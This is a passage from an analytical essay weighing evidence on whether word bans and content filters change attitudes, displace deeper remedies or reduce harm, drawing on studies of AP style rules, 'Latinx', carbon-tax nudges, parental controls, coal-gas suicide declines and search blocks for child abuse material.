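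Packer could fairly say that the AP moved opinion partly by withholding an unpleasant fact, which is his general complaint about equity language. A defender of the ban could answer that many stories about immigrants don't need to give their legal status at every mention, and that the old phrase made that status the main thing readers knew about them.

These results also make the AP ban a limited test of the treadmill, because most of the time no new label replaced the banned one. The effect on support for border security was unclear in 2013, appeared in 2014 and was still present in 2017. The benefit might have faded if a new label had been in use and gathering stigma.

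### A pronoun and a diagnosis

Sweden's experience with "hen" involved adding a word rather than removing one. A children's book brought the pronoun, a gender-neutral alternative to "han" (he) and "hon" (she), to public attention in 2012. One conservative newspaper printed the word once in 2010 and 113 times in 2012, according to *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language*. The Swedish Language Council cautiously recommended "hen" in 2013, but public authorities could decide whether to use it.

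Tavits and Pérez (2019), in *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, tested whether using the Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" affects opinions. In three survey experiments, they assigned participants a pronoun to use, for example when describing a picture of someone walking a dog. Participants also wrote a story about a person running for office. Those who had used "hen" were less likely to give their character a man's name. They also expressed more positive attitudes towards women and LGBT people in public life.

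Feminine pronouns had similar effects, so the benefit didn't depend on having a new, neutral word. Tavits and Pérez think both pronouns made men less prominent in people's minds, and did so more automatically than deliberately. The experiments can't show how long the effect would last outside a survey.

*Language influences public attitudes toward gender equality* (2019) found some evidence that such effects weaken when researchers draw attention to social norms about acceptable behaviour. A taboo list also draws attention to these norms, so people who use "hen" without thinking about it may respond differently from employees whose manager has told them to use it.

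Attitudes also influence which words people choose. *What do they mean?*, a review of research on pronouns, describes surveys in which Swedes' opinion of "hen" went from negative to positive between 2012 and 2015. People on the left and people with less sexist views used it more. Comparing users of "hen" with everyone else would therefore exaggerate the pronoun's effect on attitudes. *Beyond She and He* reports that Swedes now widely accept the word, but this doesn't show that they have become less prejudiced.

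Labels can influence experts too. In a 2010 study, John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff gave 516 mental health clinicians, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates, a short description of a Mr Williams, who had failed to keep to his treatment programme. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *The real stigma of substance use disorders*, the descriptions were identical except that half called him "a substance abuser" and half said he had "a substance use disorder". Clinicians who read "abuser" were more likely to think that he was to blame and should be punished. The label made no clear difference to how threatening they thought he was.

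Each clinician read a randomly assigned label, so the result counts against the view that words only follow attitudes. But the two labels make different claims about Mr Williams, since "abuser" suggests that he is doing something wrong and "disorder" suggests that he is ill. The study is therefore better evidence for changing a misleading description than for replacing a word with a near-synonym.

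A well-meant change in wording can also have an unwanted effect. German has separate words for male and female teachers, and reformers often recommend using both. In an experiment summarised in *Language, Cognition, and Gender*, such pairs made women in various occupations more visible, but lowered people's estimates of salaries in jobs done mostly by women.

### The reaction to "Latinx"

"Latinx" is a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". Pew Research Center (2020) found that about one in four Hispanic adults in the United States had heard of it and only 3% used it. Some politicians have banned the new word. Sarah Huckabee Sanders called it insensitive and banned it from state offices on her first day as governor of Arkansas, in January 2023.

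Packer attributes the backlash to the gap between equity language and ordinary speech. Drawing on seven experiments, *The X Factor* (D'Urso and Roman, 2024) instead attributes it to resistance to including LGBTQ people in Latino identity. Politicians who used "Latinx" lost support among Latinos who held this view but might otherwise have backed Democrats. Roman told CommonWealth Beacon that voters took the word as a sign that the speaker favoured including LGBTQ and gender-nonconforming people, and that neither respect for Spanish nor resentment of intellectuals explained the backlash.

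D'Urso and Roman also found that Hispanic voters with negative views of LGBTQ people moved further towards Donald Trump between 2016 and 2020 in areas where people often searched for "Latinx" online. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because those areas may have differed in other ways, including how much local candidates talked about gender.

The backlash may not matter much in elections. Reich and Long's *Could Opposition to Gender-Neutral Language Become a Wedge Issue?* found, in a nationally representative survey, that most people who opposed the word already disliked Democrats. Where opposition cut across party lines, it didn't affect opinions of then-President Joe Biden.

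Both findings could be true, because a word can reduce support for a candidate in an experiment that draws attention to it, yet make little difference to voters who have many other reasons to like or dislike a president. In either case, people are judging the speaker. The experiments with "Latinx" don't show that the word made anyone more or less hostile to LGBTQ people.

### Readers, speakers and prisons

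A newspaper's style rule can affect its readers, its writers and the people it writes about. The AP study has strong evidence only about readers, most of whom didn't know a phrase had been banned and so weren't obeying the ban or resenting it.

The study also has a little evidence about writers. Around three-quarters of the relative fall in "illegal immigrant" came from articles outlets took from the AP. In daily print newspapers the figure was about 96%, and the papers' own articles hardly changed. Journalists outside the AP had been printing its new wording for years, but most evidently didn't adopt it themselves. The most left-leaning quarter of papers may have been an exception, though the evidence is weak.

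The phrase is still in use, and a style rule at one news agency could not counteract years of political campaigning. Mother Jones' *Anti-Immigrant Language Is Rising* reports that hostile language about immigrants has spread beyond Donald Trump's supporters, and notes that Trevor Noah joked about "20 million illegal immigrants" while hosting the 2025 Grammy Awards.

None of these experiments tested what happens to a hostile person who has to stop using a slur, which is the case that matters most to Žižek. Such a person may find a substitute, as social media users do, or may keep quiet and think the same as before. The AP ban mostly changed the attitudes of moderate readers, which gives little reason to expect much change in committed racists. Žižek could therefore be right about them even though words clearly shape some attitudes.

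Packer's point about prisons also holds. Opinion could change policy through elections, but Djourelova found no significant effect on the Republican vote for president, the Senate or the House, either in the survey or in the official results. A 0.8-point fall in support for border security is unlikely to have made many immigrants safer or better paid.

Words can affect people more directly when the reader has power over the person described. A clinician who thinks Mr Williams deserves punishment may treat real patients more harshly, and a different label on their records might improve their care. Kelly and Westerhoff measured only what clinicians said about an imaginary patient, so they couldn't tell whether changing the label would improve real patients' care.

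## Whether a visible fix displaces a deeper one

Packer suspects that organisations write language guides because they can't bring about the justice they want. If he is right, the guides may achieve little, but they don't displace a deeper remedy, because the organisations had none to give up. The fifth premise of the Potemkin-village objection is a more serious charge, that people who could act on the cause of a harm do less about it because a filter has removed its visible signs.

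This premise joins two claims. One is that people mistake a clean surface for safety (false security), and the other is that they put less effort into the causes (substitution). Either can be true without the other. A father may wrongly trust a filter, but it hasn't replaced any checking if he never meant to look at his daughter's phone. A manager may know that a blocklist is weak and still buy one instead of hiring moderators, because it gives her something to show the board.

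### Walls and theatre

In an essay for the SSRC, McKelvey responds to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after which Facebook promised to remove all content denying the legitimacy of the election. He compares automated moderation to the wall around a state or a rich neighbourhood, a "symbolic barrier that creates the perception of harmony amid growing discord". In his view, companies treat right-wing extremism as a problem of content, to be solved by an endless series of small decisions about posts, and so never address the history that produces it. He thinks automated moderation protects the company's brand as much as its users.

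McKelvey points out that 55% of Republicans still believed that illegal voting or rigging had put Joe Biden in office. This figure is weak evidence against moderation, because nobody knows what it would have been without moderation, and Republicans could hear the same claim from politicians. He also gives no example of anyone who did less about racism because Facebook was filtering posts.

He grants that filtering can be effective, especially alongside laws against hate speech, and wants it to become a small part of something larger. His model is Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the country's treatment of Indigenous people and made 94 recommendations, only a few of them about the media. Facebook had commissioned a civil rights audit, whose recommendations included specific programmes against organised hatred of Muslims, Jews and others. The company was therefore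 paying for advice on deeper remedies while it ran its filters, though following such advice costs much more than commissioning it.

Critics who accuse AI companies of "safety theater" similarly argue that when a filter blocks a prompt, users assume the company has made the model itself safe. They add that serious faults may go uncorrected because few outsiders see the outputs that would reveal them. In their view, companies filter mainly to avoid liability. They reason that a company that thought a model dangerous would not release it, since someone else will soon build a copy without the filter.

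Other people in the same debate reply that hardly anyone is fooled. They doubt that anyone who thinks an image generator is safe would change their mind after seeing it produce one violent picture. They say most users already know the technology can do harm, regard the filter as a superficial fix, and differ only in how much they care about the underlying problem. They also think some filtering is justified, because people had tricked a bot built on GPT-3 into making violent threats.

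The critics partly support this reply, because they also complain that the public sees filters as censorship or corporate self-protection and has come to distrust AI safety work as a result. People who think that way have not been falsely reassured. Filters could still mislead legislators or the company's own managers, who might take polite output as a sign that a model has no covert bias. But both sides relied on impressions and a few tweets. A survey of what users believe about filtered models would have been more useful.

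### What removal counts leave out

Statistics can make moderation look effective even when users aren't fooled by the filter itself. According to a Facebook transparency report that McKelvey quotes, the company removed 9.8 million items of "organized hate", and its software found 98.6% of them. He calls this a seeming success, then adds that organised hate was "up 612.5 percent" since Facebook began tracking it in late 2019. Neither percentage shows how much hatred there was on Facebook.

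The first figure is a share of the items that Facebook removed, not of all the hateful items on the site. Suppose users post a million hateful items, the software finds 69,000 of them, and users report another 1,000. Facebook removes all 70,000 and can truthfully announce that its software found 98.6% of them, although 93% of the hateful items are still online. The percentage would rise if users stopped reporting.

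The second figure appears to contain a mistake. Facebook's count for the last quarter of 2019 was 1.6 million, and 9.8 million is 612.5% of that, so the rise is 512.5%. More importantly, the figure measures removals, which can rise because of better detection as well as more hatred, as could Facebook's deletion count in 2017. The table uses invented post counts to show two ways removals could rise from 1.6 million to 9.8 million.

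| | Hateful items posted | Share removed | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 million | 10% | 1.6 million | 14.4 million |
| Hatred grows | 98 million | 10% | 9.8 million | 88.2 million |
| Detection improves | 16 million | 61% | 9.8 million | 6.2 million |

McKelvey takes the rise in detected hatred as a sign that hatred is growing, in which case six times as much of it is now online. Facebook could just as easily present the rise as a sign of growing vigilance. If better detection explains it, there is now less than half as much hatred online.

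A prevalence measure comes closer to what users experience. The platform takes a random sample of the occasions on which someone saw a piece of content, whether or not its software flagged the content, and asks people to judge each one. Then

prevalence = views of hateful content / all views.

In late 2020, Facebook began publishing estimates of how often users see hate speech, starting with 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views. The sample includes posts that the software missed, and posts with more views count for more.

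Measuring something so rare takes large samples. A sample of 10,000 views would contain about 10 hateful ones, and by chance alone the next sample could easily contain 7 or 13. The platform would need roughly 800,000 views in each sample to detect a 10% fall in prevalence with simple random sampling. An average can also hide concentrated harm, since a prevalence of 0.1% is compatible with most people seeing no hatred and a small minority seeing it every day.

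Even a perfectly accurate prevalence figure measures only exposure. McKelvey's main complaint is that companies judge success by how well they isolate hateful material while the wider harm festers. A company could make that mistake as easily by tracking prevalence as by counting removals.

### Rules that ask for a list

Regulators can encourage false security by accepting a filter as evidence of safety. In 2024 guidance, China's national cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI services to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, covering political content as well as discrimination. An inspector can count the keywords, but a provider could reach the minimum with badly chosen ones.

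But besides the list, the guidance also told providers to test their models with sample questions. It required at least 90% of the answers to be acceptable and allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it ought to answer. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. Such tests are harder to satisfy with a facade, but they measure only what a model says, and the government decides which answers are acceptable.

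Governments may also like filters because they make other regulation seem less urgent. Stoilova and colleagues suggest this may be one reason governments favour parental controls, and think companies may supply them partly to fend off regulation. If so, the people with the most power over the causes of harm would be substituting filters for deeper fixes. But Stoilova and colleagues are speculating about motives, and they reviewed research on families, not governments.

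### A nudge and a carbon tax

The best-known experiments on substitution concern climate policy. They test whether a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose otherwise, reduces support for a tax. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein's *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* traces the work to a remark by Richard Thaler, an economist who helped make nudges popular. He had said that people who worried about this effect cited only a newspaper opinion piece by Loewenstein and a colleague. After two of the researchers read the remark, all three sketched an experiment.

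In the first of their six studies, 201 people recruited online read about a nudge that would enrol households in renewable energy plans unless they opted out, and a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions. Half the participants, chosen at random, then decided only whether to impose the tax, while the rest could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second, even though the second group could choose both policies.

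The researchers repeated this with several changes. In some versions, people decided on one policy before hearing about the other. The table shows support for the carbon tax.

| Version | Tax alone or first | Nudge also offered, or first |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Same, but stressing the tax's cost | 46% | 38% |
| Cost stressed, in a new sample | 45% | 26% |
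| Same, but the nudge concerned pensions | 44% | 44% |
| One decision at a time | 61% | 43% |
| One at a time, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| One at a time, final study | 70% | 60% |
| Same, but people learned that the nudge does little | 70% | 72% |

The climate experiments together show a clear effect, although none of the gaps of ten points or less was statistically significant by itself. Hearing about the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. The pension nudge didn't change support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared outside climate policy, when a nudge towards saving for retirement cut support for expanding social security from 59% to 41%.

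Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, even though a carbon tax would reduce emissions far more. The public policy graduates, over half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, made the same mistake. Hagmann and colleagues think a cheap option gives people false hope of solving the problem without paying for it. This combines false security with substitution, much as premise 5 does. But correct beliefs don't guarantee protection against this effect, since even participants who knew that the tax was more effective were less likely to choose it when they could have the nudge.

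The last row of the table is the most useful for anyone who runs a filter. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax recovered and support for the nudge hardly changed. Likewise, a platform might be able to keep its filter without creating a facade by publishing what the filter misses.

All these decisions were hypothetical, and participants made them within minutes of reading about the policies. The studies show that an easy remedy can make people less willing to support a costly one, but they don't show how often this changes which remedies are adopted.

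### Players and rules

Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, use this result to criticize their own field. They had spent about two decades looking for ways to help individuals eat better, save more and use less energy. They now think such work encourages people to see social problems as failures of individuals (the "i-frame") rather than of the system of rules and institutions (the "s-frame"). They compare individual remedies to helping people play a game better, and systemic remedies to changing its rules.

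In a field study in Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they had done to save energy were less supportive of a carbon tax. A meta-analysis of many studies found that acting to protect the environment slightly reduces support for environmental policy. Remedies also compete for money, officials' time and researchers' attention, even if public opinion doesn't change.

Chater and Loewenstein's point about evidence applies particularly well to filters. Researchers can easily run a randomised trial of two versions of a tax letter, but can rarely give half a country a different tax system, so an official who insists on trial evidence will tend to choose small remedies. Similarly, a school can count the pages its filter blocked on the first day. A programme against racism may take years to show a result, and its effect may be impossible to separate from that of other events.

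The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote the book *Nudge* with Thaler and worked in the White House, replied that he had never seen a nudge displace a stronger policy. He dismissed the surveys as unreliable. He said that some behavioural scientists' enthusiasm for individual remedies could not possibly appear in a list of 100 reasons why systemic reform hasn't happened on a problem such as climate change.

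Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, answer that other senior policymakers have told them of seeing cases of displacement. Neither set of recollections is strong evidence. Chater and Loewenstein concede that displacement isn't one of the most important causes of slow progress on climate change, compared with political and commercial interests. Critics of word filters should probably make a similar concession, since racism has long survived in places that never had a filter.

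Another reply cites England's plastic bag charge, which changed people's behaviour and increased their support for other charges on plastic. Chater and Loewenstein object that the charge was a change in the rules, so the case doesn't show an individual remedy building support for a systemic one. But they accept that individual remedies sometimes build support for larger ones, and that the two kinds should work together. They worry less that researchers oversell nudges than that policymakers "overbuy" them, hoping to avoid harder decisions.

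A filter is hard to classify because, according to Chater and Loewenstein, the kind of remedy depends on which game one is looking at. A ban on displaying cigarettes nudges shoppers but imposes a rule on shops. Similarly, a platform's blocklist imposes a rule on its users but barely changes the company's business or the society its users live in. The climate experiments are therefore more like a parent's decision to install a filter than a platform's decision to run one.

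### Experiments that found no displacement

Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, looked for the same effect in Iran and Australia. In the first experiment, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated ten climate policies. One group saw mostly individual remedies, such as lifestyle changes, another saw mostly systemic ones, such as regulations, and a third saw an equal mixture. In the second experiment, about 620 members of the Australian public either saw eight policies, all individual or all systemic, or took a science quiz.

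What people had seen made no detectable difference to their support for government action on climate change, their belief that society needed major changes, or how much responsibility they assigned to the government. Most saw little conflict between individual and systemic remedies. Members of the Australian public who reported encountering more individual remedies in everyday life supported climate policy slightly less, but they were also less likely to think individual remedies could replace systemic ones. The correlation with policy support also doesn't establish causation.

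Ghasemi and colleagues were mainly following up a later set of American experiments, in which people who had read about individual remedies then proposed more of them. They suspect that participants who were asked to invent policies copied the ones they had just read. They also think Americans may be more inclined to see the two kinds of remedy as competing.

Their results don't directly contradict the carbon tax studies. Ghasemi's participants only rated the individual remedies, while Hagmann's could adopt one. Perhaps people lose interest in a costly remedy only when they feel they have already done something about the problem. If so, people who install a filter should be more likely to lose interest in a deeper fix than people who only read about filters. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the difference between countries could explain the results equally well.

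Raimi (2022) thinks displacement is real but avoidable. She advises campaigners to promote specific actions that have a large effect and are clearly related to the policy they want, to describe those effects accurately, and to present the actions as steps towards a larger goal. Choosing actions related to the policy carries some risk, since Hagmann's nudge displaced support only for a policy on the same problem, so accuracy becomes more important. A school following this advice might introduce a chat filter as the first part of a programme against bullying and tell parents how much abuse it is likely to miss.

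### Parents with filters

Families provide more direct evidence, because parents can use a filter and also do the deeper work of setting rules, talking to their children and checking what they do online. Zawya (2017) reports that researchers who had found little benefit from filters worried that filters might give parents "false assurance", but had not measured this effect.

Stoilova and colleagues cite surveys from Norway, Germany, Poland, Spain and Russia in which between half and three-quarters of parents thought parental controls would help them feel more in control and make their child safer. But between a third and two-thirds didn't know how or whether the tools would work. The Digital Wellness Lab, which studies how media affect children, cites research suggesting that control software may reduce parents' stress. Lower stress could reflect a false sense of security, or just that parents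 have one less thing to worry about.

If filters displaced supervision, parents with filters should supervise less than they otherwise would. *Protecting Teens Online* (2005), a Pew Research Center survey of American families, reports that the share of parents of online teenagers who had a filter at home rose from 41% in 2000 to 54% in 2004. The share with rules about when or how long their children could go online did not fall over the same period (61% in 2000, 64% in 2004).

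The groups of parents most likely to use filters were often also the most likely to supervise in other ways. Mothers reported both filters and rules more often than fathers did. Among parents of 12- to 14-year-olds, 60% had a filter and 70% had checked which sites their child visited, compared with 49% and 55% among parents of older teenagers. But parents with a college education checked more and were no more likely to have a filter. Pew didn't publish a comparison of supervision in homes with and without a filter, so the parents who filtered in each group may not have been the ones who checked.

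Stoilova and colleagues' review similarly found that parents who wanted to be more involved in what their children did online used controls more, as did stricter parents with more rules. One small American study hints at the opposite. Parents with technical skills used software to monitor their children, while those who didn't know about such tools did more of the monitoring themselves.

*Media regulation strategies in parents of 4- to 16-year-old children and adolescents*, a survey of parents, found that technical controls correlated only weakly with every other kind of supervision.

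Parents used technical controls more with older children and other kinds of supervision more with younger ones. They may be replacing supervision with software as their children grow up, or teenagers may have more devices with controls. Weak correlations don't fit well with strong substitution, which would make them clearly negative, or with a strong tendency to do both, which would make them clearly positive.

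Even a clear positive correlation between filter use and supervision would not rule out substitution. Suppose worried parents install a filter and check their child's phone four times a week, but would check five times without it, while relaxed parents install no filter and check once. A survey would find that parents with filters check four times as often as parents without, even though the filter had reduced checking. As with exposure, separating the filter's effect from that of parental worry would take a randomised trial, but it would have to measure supervision, and Stoilova and colleagues found no such trial.

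Less supervision would probably matter. One American study in the review looked at adolescent girls who had been maltreated. Those whose parents took an active part in their online safety saw less sexual content and received fewer sexual approaches, but control software alone made no such difference.

### From carbon taxes to word filters

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether word filters displace deeper remedies. In a simple test modelled on the carbon tax experiment, researchers could ask school governors to vote on a costly anti-bullying programme, and offer half of them a cheap chat filter as well. A more convincing study would track schools' actual spending on counsellors and training before and after they bought a filter, and compare it with spending at similar schools that didn't.

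The rival hypothesis is that filters and deeper work go together. The same concern can lead people to do both, as it seems to in many families. A filter can also make the deeper work easier by showing a school which pupils are in trouble or directing someone who searches for self-harm to a source of help. A moderator who no longer has to delete slurs by hand has more time for conversations that need human judgment. These mechanisms are plausible, but for word filters they have no more direct evidence than substitution does.

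In the absence of direct evidence, it helps to ask how much substitution it would take to make a filter worse than nothing. Let *p* be the amount by which the filter lowers the probability that anyone carries out the deeper remedy, and *e* the harm that the remedy would prevent. The expected loss from displacement, *d*, is then *pe*. With *b* for the harm that the filter prevents and *c* for the harm it does directly, the filter is worse than nothing when

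*p* > (*b* − *c*) / *e*.

Suppose a filter prevents 10 units of harm and causes 2, for a net benefit of 8, and the deeper remedy would prevent 100. The filter does net damage if it lowers the chance of the remedy by more than 8 percentage points. Support for the carbon tax fell by up to 19 points in Hagmann's experiments, but a fall in support is not the same as a fall in the chance that a government acts. If the remedy had only a 5% chance to begin with, a filter that eliminated that chance would sacrifice 5 units of expected benefit and still be worth having.

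The objection is weaker when the deeper remedy is very ambitious. Undoing generations of racism would prevent an enormous amount of harm, but a blocklist can hardly make it much less likely. Substitution is a greater danger when the deeper remedy is modest, affordable and competing for the same money. A school that buys monitoring software with money it would otherwise have spent on a counsellor loses the whole benefit of the counsellor.

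## Reducing harm without removing its causes

Unlike a filter, a counsellor can treat a pupil's despair. The sixth premise of the Potemkin-village objection makes the stronger claim that only work like the counsellor's helps. If that were true, closing one outlet for a harm would change the harm's form but leave the total about the same. Researchers have tested this in a few cases, the best of which does not involve the internet.

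### What makes a cause a root cause

A root cause of a harm would keep producing it even if one way of causing it were blocked. Root causes are hard to identify because most harms have several causes. Suppose a man loses his job, becomes depressed, and kills himself with something he has at home. Without the job loss, the depression or the means, he might have lived. The depression seems deeper than the means because it could have led him to another method, but calling it the root cause doesn't show that it would have.

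Opportunity is therefore a cause too. If *N* people are in crisis, *a* is the share who attempt suicide and *f* is the share of attempts that kill, then

deaths = *N* × *a* × *f*.

Halving *f* saves as many lives as halving *N*. Helping people out of the crisis is better in every other way, since someone who survives a less lethal method may still be in despair. But premise 6 implies that lowering *f* achieves nothing, which is true only if people switch to methods that are just as lethal.

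### Laws that treat technology as the source

*KOSA isn't designed to help kids* (danah boyd, 2024) makes one of the most forceful arguments for addressing the causes of harm. In it, boyd, who has long studied young people online, attacks the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in the US Congress that would make technology companies responsible for designing safer products.

Supporters of such laws point out that depression and suicidal thoughts increased among young people as social media and phones spread. In reply, boyd says they also increased alongside awareness of climate change, the opioid epidemic, school shootings and student debt, and that each of these explains only part of the problem. The essay argues that companies can't design these problems away, just as schools haven't managed to stop bullying despite having every incentive to. It calls instead for affordable mental health care,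 more trusted adults outside the family, and outreach workers who would look for distressed young people online. If laws block young people from the communities where they seek support, it warns, their pain "will just become less visible".

This is a good argument against expecting much from product design, and a good reason to worry about young people who have nowhere else to turn, but it doesn't establish premise 6. As a volunteer for Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, boyd saw that a television series about suicide could be a trigger for teenagers already at risk. Exposure is then one of several causes, and removing it can prevent some deaths even if the others remain. *Nerd Harder* (2025), a later study of child safety laws, takes the more moderate position that design can influence outcomes but doesn't determine them, which is compatible with a filter helping a little.

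### The coal gas story

Until the 1960s, British homes used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers then gradually switched to much less toxic gas. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) examined suicides between 1960 and 1971. Deaths from domestic gas fell in every age and sex group, in step with the gas's carbon monoxide content. Kreitman concluded that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have caused the change.

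The systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* gives suicide rates per 100,000 for several places. The last column is the rate for all suicides minus the rate for gas suicides.

| | Gas suicides | All suicides | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | 10.40 → 1.75 | 24.15 → 16.15 | 13.75 → 14.40 |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | 4.21 → 0.21 | 9.10 → 8.16 | 4.89 → 7.95 |
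| Northern Ireland, 1964 to 1988 | 2.06 → 0 | 5.42 → 9.69 | 3.36 → 9.69 |

In England and Wales, gas suicides fell by 8.65 and suicides by other methods rose by 0.65, so the rise offset at most about 8% of the fall. In a less favourable analysis from the same review, suicides by other methods became 28% more common. Applied to the figures in the table, that increase would offset about 45% of the fall in gas suicides, leaving more than half of the benefit.

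Popular accounts sometimes leave out this partial offset. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, for example, describes the British decline as happening without compensatory increases in other methods. Kreitman's data show that suicide by other methods generally increased, markedly in some groups, though not enough to cancel out the decline.

In Scotland, suicides by other methods rose by about three-quarters as much as gas suicides fell, which looks like large-scale substitution. Removing toxic gas also seemed to have had less effect in the Netherlands. In *Crime as Opportunity*, Clarke and Mayhew (1989) examined both countries and concluded that other kinds of suicide were increasing at the same time for separate reasons, which masked the benefit. Total suicides rose in Northern Ireland, but the comparison covers 24 years and a violent conflict, so it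 is weak evidence about the effect of removing toxic gas.

Evidence on unemployment supports their explanation. British suicide rates had usually risen with unemployment, but between 1962 and 1971 suicide fell while unemployment rose. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found that suicides not involving gas still followed unemployment closely, with a correlation of +0.88 from 1955 to 1980. Two series that both drift upwards will correlate even if they are unrelated, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was complex and largely indirect. Still, whatever was driving people to suicide seems to have persisted, and may have grown stronger, while the number of suicides in England and Wales fell by a third.

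Other countries have had similar results. Sri Lanka withdrew its most toxic pesticides over two decades, and suicides fell by half with no compensating increase in suicides by other methods. In Samoa, suicides rose after a lethal weedkiller arrived and fell after the government banned it, but the number of attempts didn't follow the same pattern. In the formula, the change in deaths came from *f* rather than *N* × *a*.

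Conversely, the spread of a new method can increase the total number of suicides. *Suicide epidemics* examined three periods in which a new method of gassing spread, two in England and Wales and one in Taiwan. Among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, gassing suicides rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while other suicides fell by only 0.9. Unless despair was also increasing, most of the men who used the new method would probably not have killed themselves by an older one.

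### Why it worked

The gas accounted for 43% of suicides in England and Wales before the change. It was lethal and already in the kitchen, while the alternatives took more preparation, were less likely to kill, or frightened people more. A suicidal crisis often passes before someone has arranged a substitute. People also could not get the old gas back from the supplier.

The change also had almost no equivalent of a false positive. The new gas worked as well for cooking as the old, so millions of people who had never thought of suicide lost nothing. In the earlier formula, *c* was close to zero, which no filter of public speech can match.

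A word filter also usually leaves people an easy substitute, such as a new spelling. Blocking is most like removing coal gas when the alternative takes real effort or risk. Searches for images of child sexual abuse may be the closest online parallel, because the material is illegal and a beginner who can't find it through a search engine has to learn where else to look.

### Searches for child abuse material

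In November 2013 Google announced that it had cleaned up the results for more than 100,000 search terms related to child sexual abuse (Hui, 2013, *Google, Microsoft block child abuse search results*). Microsoft took similar steps. IT Pro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* reported that industry observers expected the blocks to have little effect because offenders often used the dark web.

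Steel (2015), in *Web-based child pornography*, compiled 72 English search terms strongly associated with this material and tracked them in the search engines' own statistics. Google searches for these terms fell by 67% in a year, while searches for adult pornography stayed level. Searches for the terms didn't rise on Yandex, a Russian competitor without similar blocks, as they should have if people had simply switched search engines. Google is so much larger that even a small part of its lost traffic should have been noticeable there.

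The 67% drop is correlated with the blocks, but they may not have caused all of it. Searches began to fall in July 2013, when the British prime minister publicly told the companies to act, four months before they announced the blocks. Steel dates the first technical controls to the middle of that year, but publicity and fear of the police could explain some of the drop. So could Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, which began that June and may have made people wary of searching Google for anything illegal. Steel also notes that this subculture changes its vocabulary quickly, so some searches may have continued in words that weren't on the list.

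The larger uncertainty is about the dark web and peer-to-peer networks, which Steel couldn't observe. Viewing an image there does no less harm to the child in it, so if everyone had moved there, there would have been no benefit. That is unlikely, because committed offenders already knew other sources, and the people a search engine can stop are mostly those just starting to look.

Researchers disagree about whether people first come across child sexual abuse material by accident. Steel saw little evidence that anyone does. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which most offenders said they had first encountered it accidentally on the open web, though offenders have an obvious reason to say so. Either way, people use ordinary search engines early in the process, so a barrier there should do the most good.

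Umbach, Hunt and a third member of their team work for Google, and the team studied a change to the warning that Google shows above the results for about 20 million queries a month. Some of these queries come from people following a news story. The old warning mostly told users how to report illegal images. In February 2025, Google replaced it in several countries with one that stressed the consequences of searching and offered anonymous help. The researchers compared nine of these countries with five where Google showed no warning, before and after the change.

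The new wording led to a 3.8-percentage-point drop, relative to the comparison countries, in the share of sessions in which someone searched for such material again. This is the gain from improving an existing warning, so the effect of having any warning could be larger. In the British version, which already had a helpline button, the share of sessions in which someone clicked it rose from 0.5% to 1.7%.

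The study has only three weeks of data from before the change, and Umbach and colleagues abandoned one check because the two groups had already been following different trends. They also followed people only to the end of a session. They admit that a user who gave up looks the same in Google's records as one who closed the page and opened a dark web browser.

### A warning on Pornhub

Pornhub has tried a more elaborate version in Britain. Its owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink chatbot evaluation*. From early 2021, users whose searches contained a banned term saw a warning that the material was illegal, along with a link to Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their sexual interest in children. In March 2022 Aylo added a chatbot called reThink, which offers the same help in a short scripted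 conversation.

Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one warning. They call this "desistance", but it's weak evidence that the warnings made people stop. The study had no comparison group without warnings, and many people may search for a given thing only once. Someone who deleted the site's tracking cookie or used a private window would also have been recorded as starting a new session.

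A brief interruption gives better evidence. The table shows the share of all British searches on Pornhub that triggered a warning.

| | What users saw | Searches with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

Searches fell by a fifth after the chatbot launched and were about 9% higher while it was off, as one would expect if it worked. But the months compared are a year apart, and Aylo had reworded the warning twice in the weeks before switching the chatbot off. The evaluators had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't estimate the effect of the block itself.

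In over a third of the sessions with a warning, users began with the banned search. Most of these users stayed on the site and watched about as many videos as other users who were warned. The easiest substitute for them was legal pornography, a kind of displacement the block's designers would welcome. The evaluators couldn't see whether the same people also looked elsewhere.

Very few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and at least 68 calls or online chats from 46 people. Some callers feared they were on a police list, and others wanted technical help removing the warning. Requests declined over time, probably in part because the same people kept seeing the same message.

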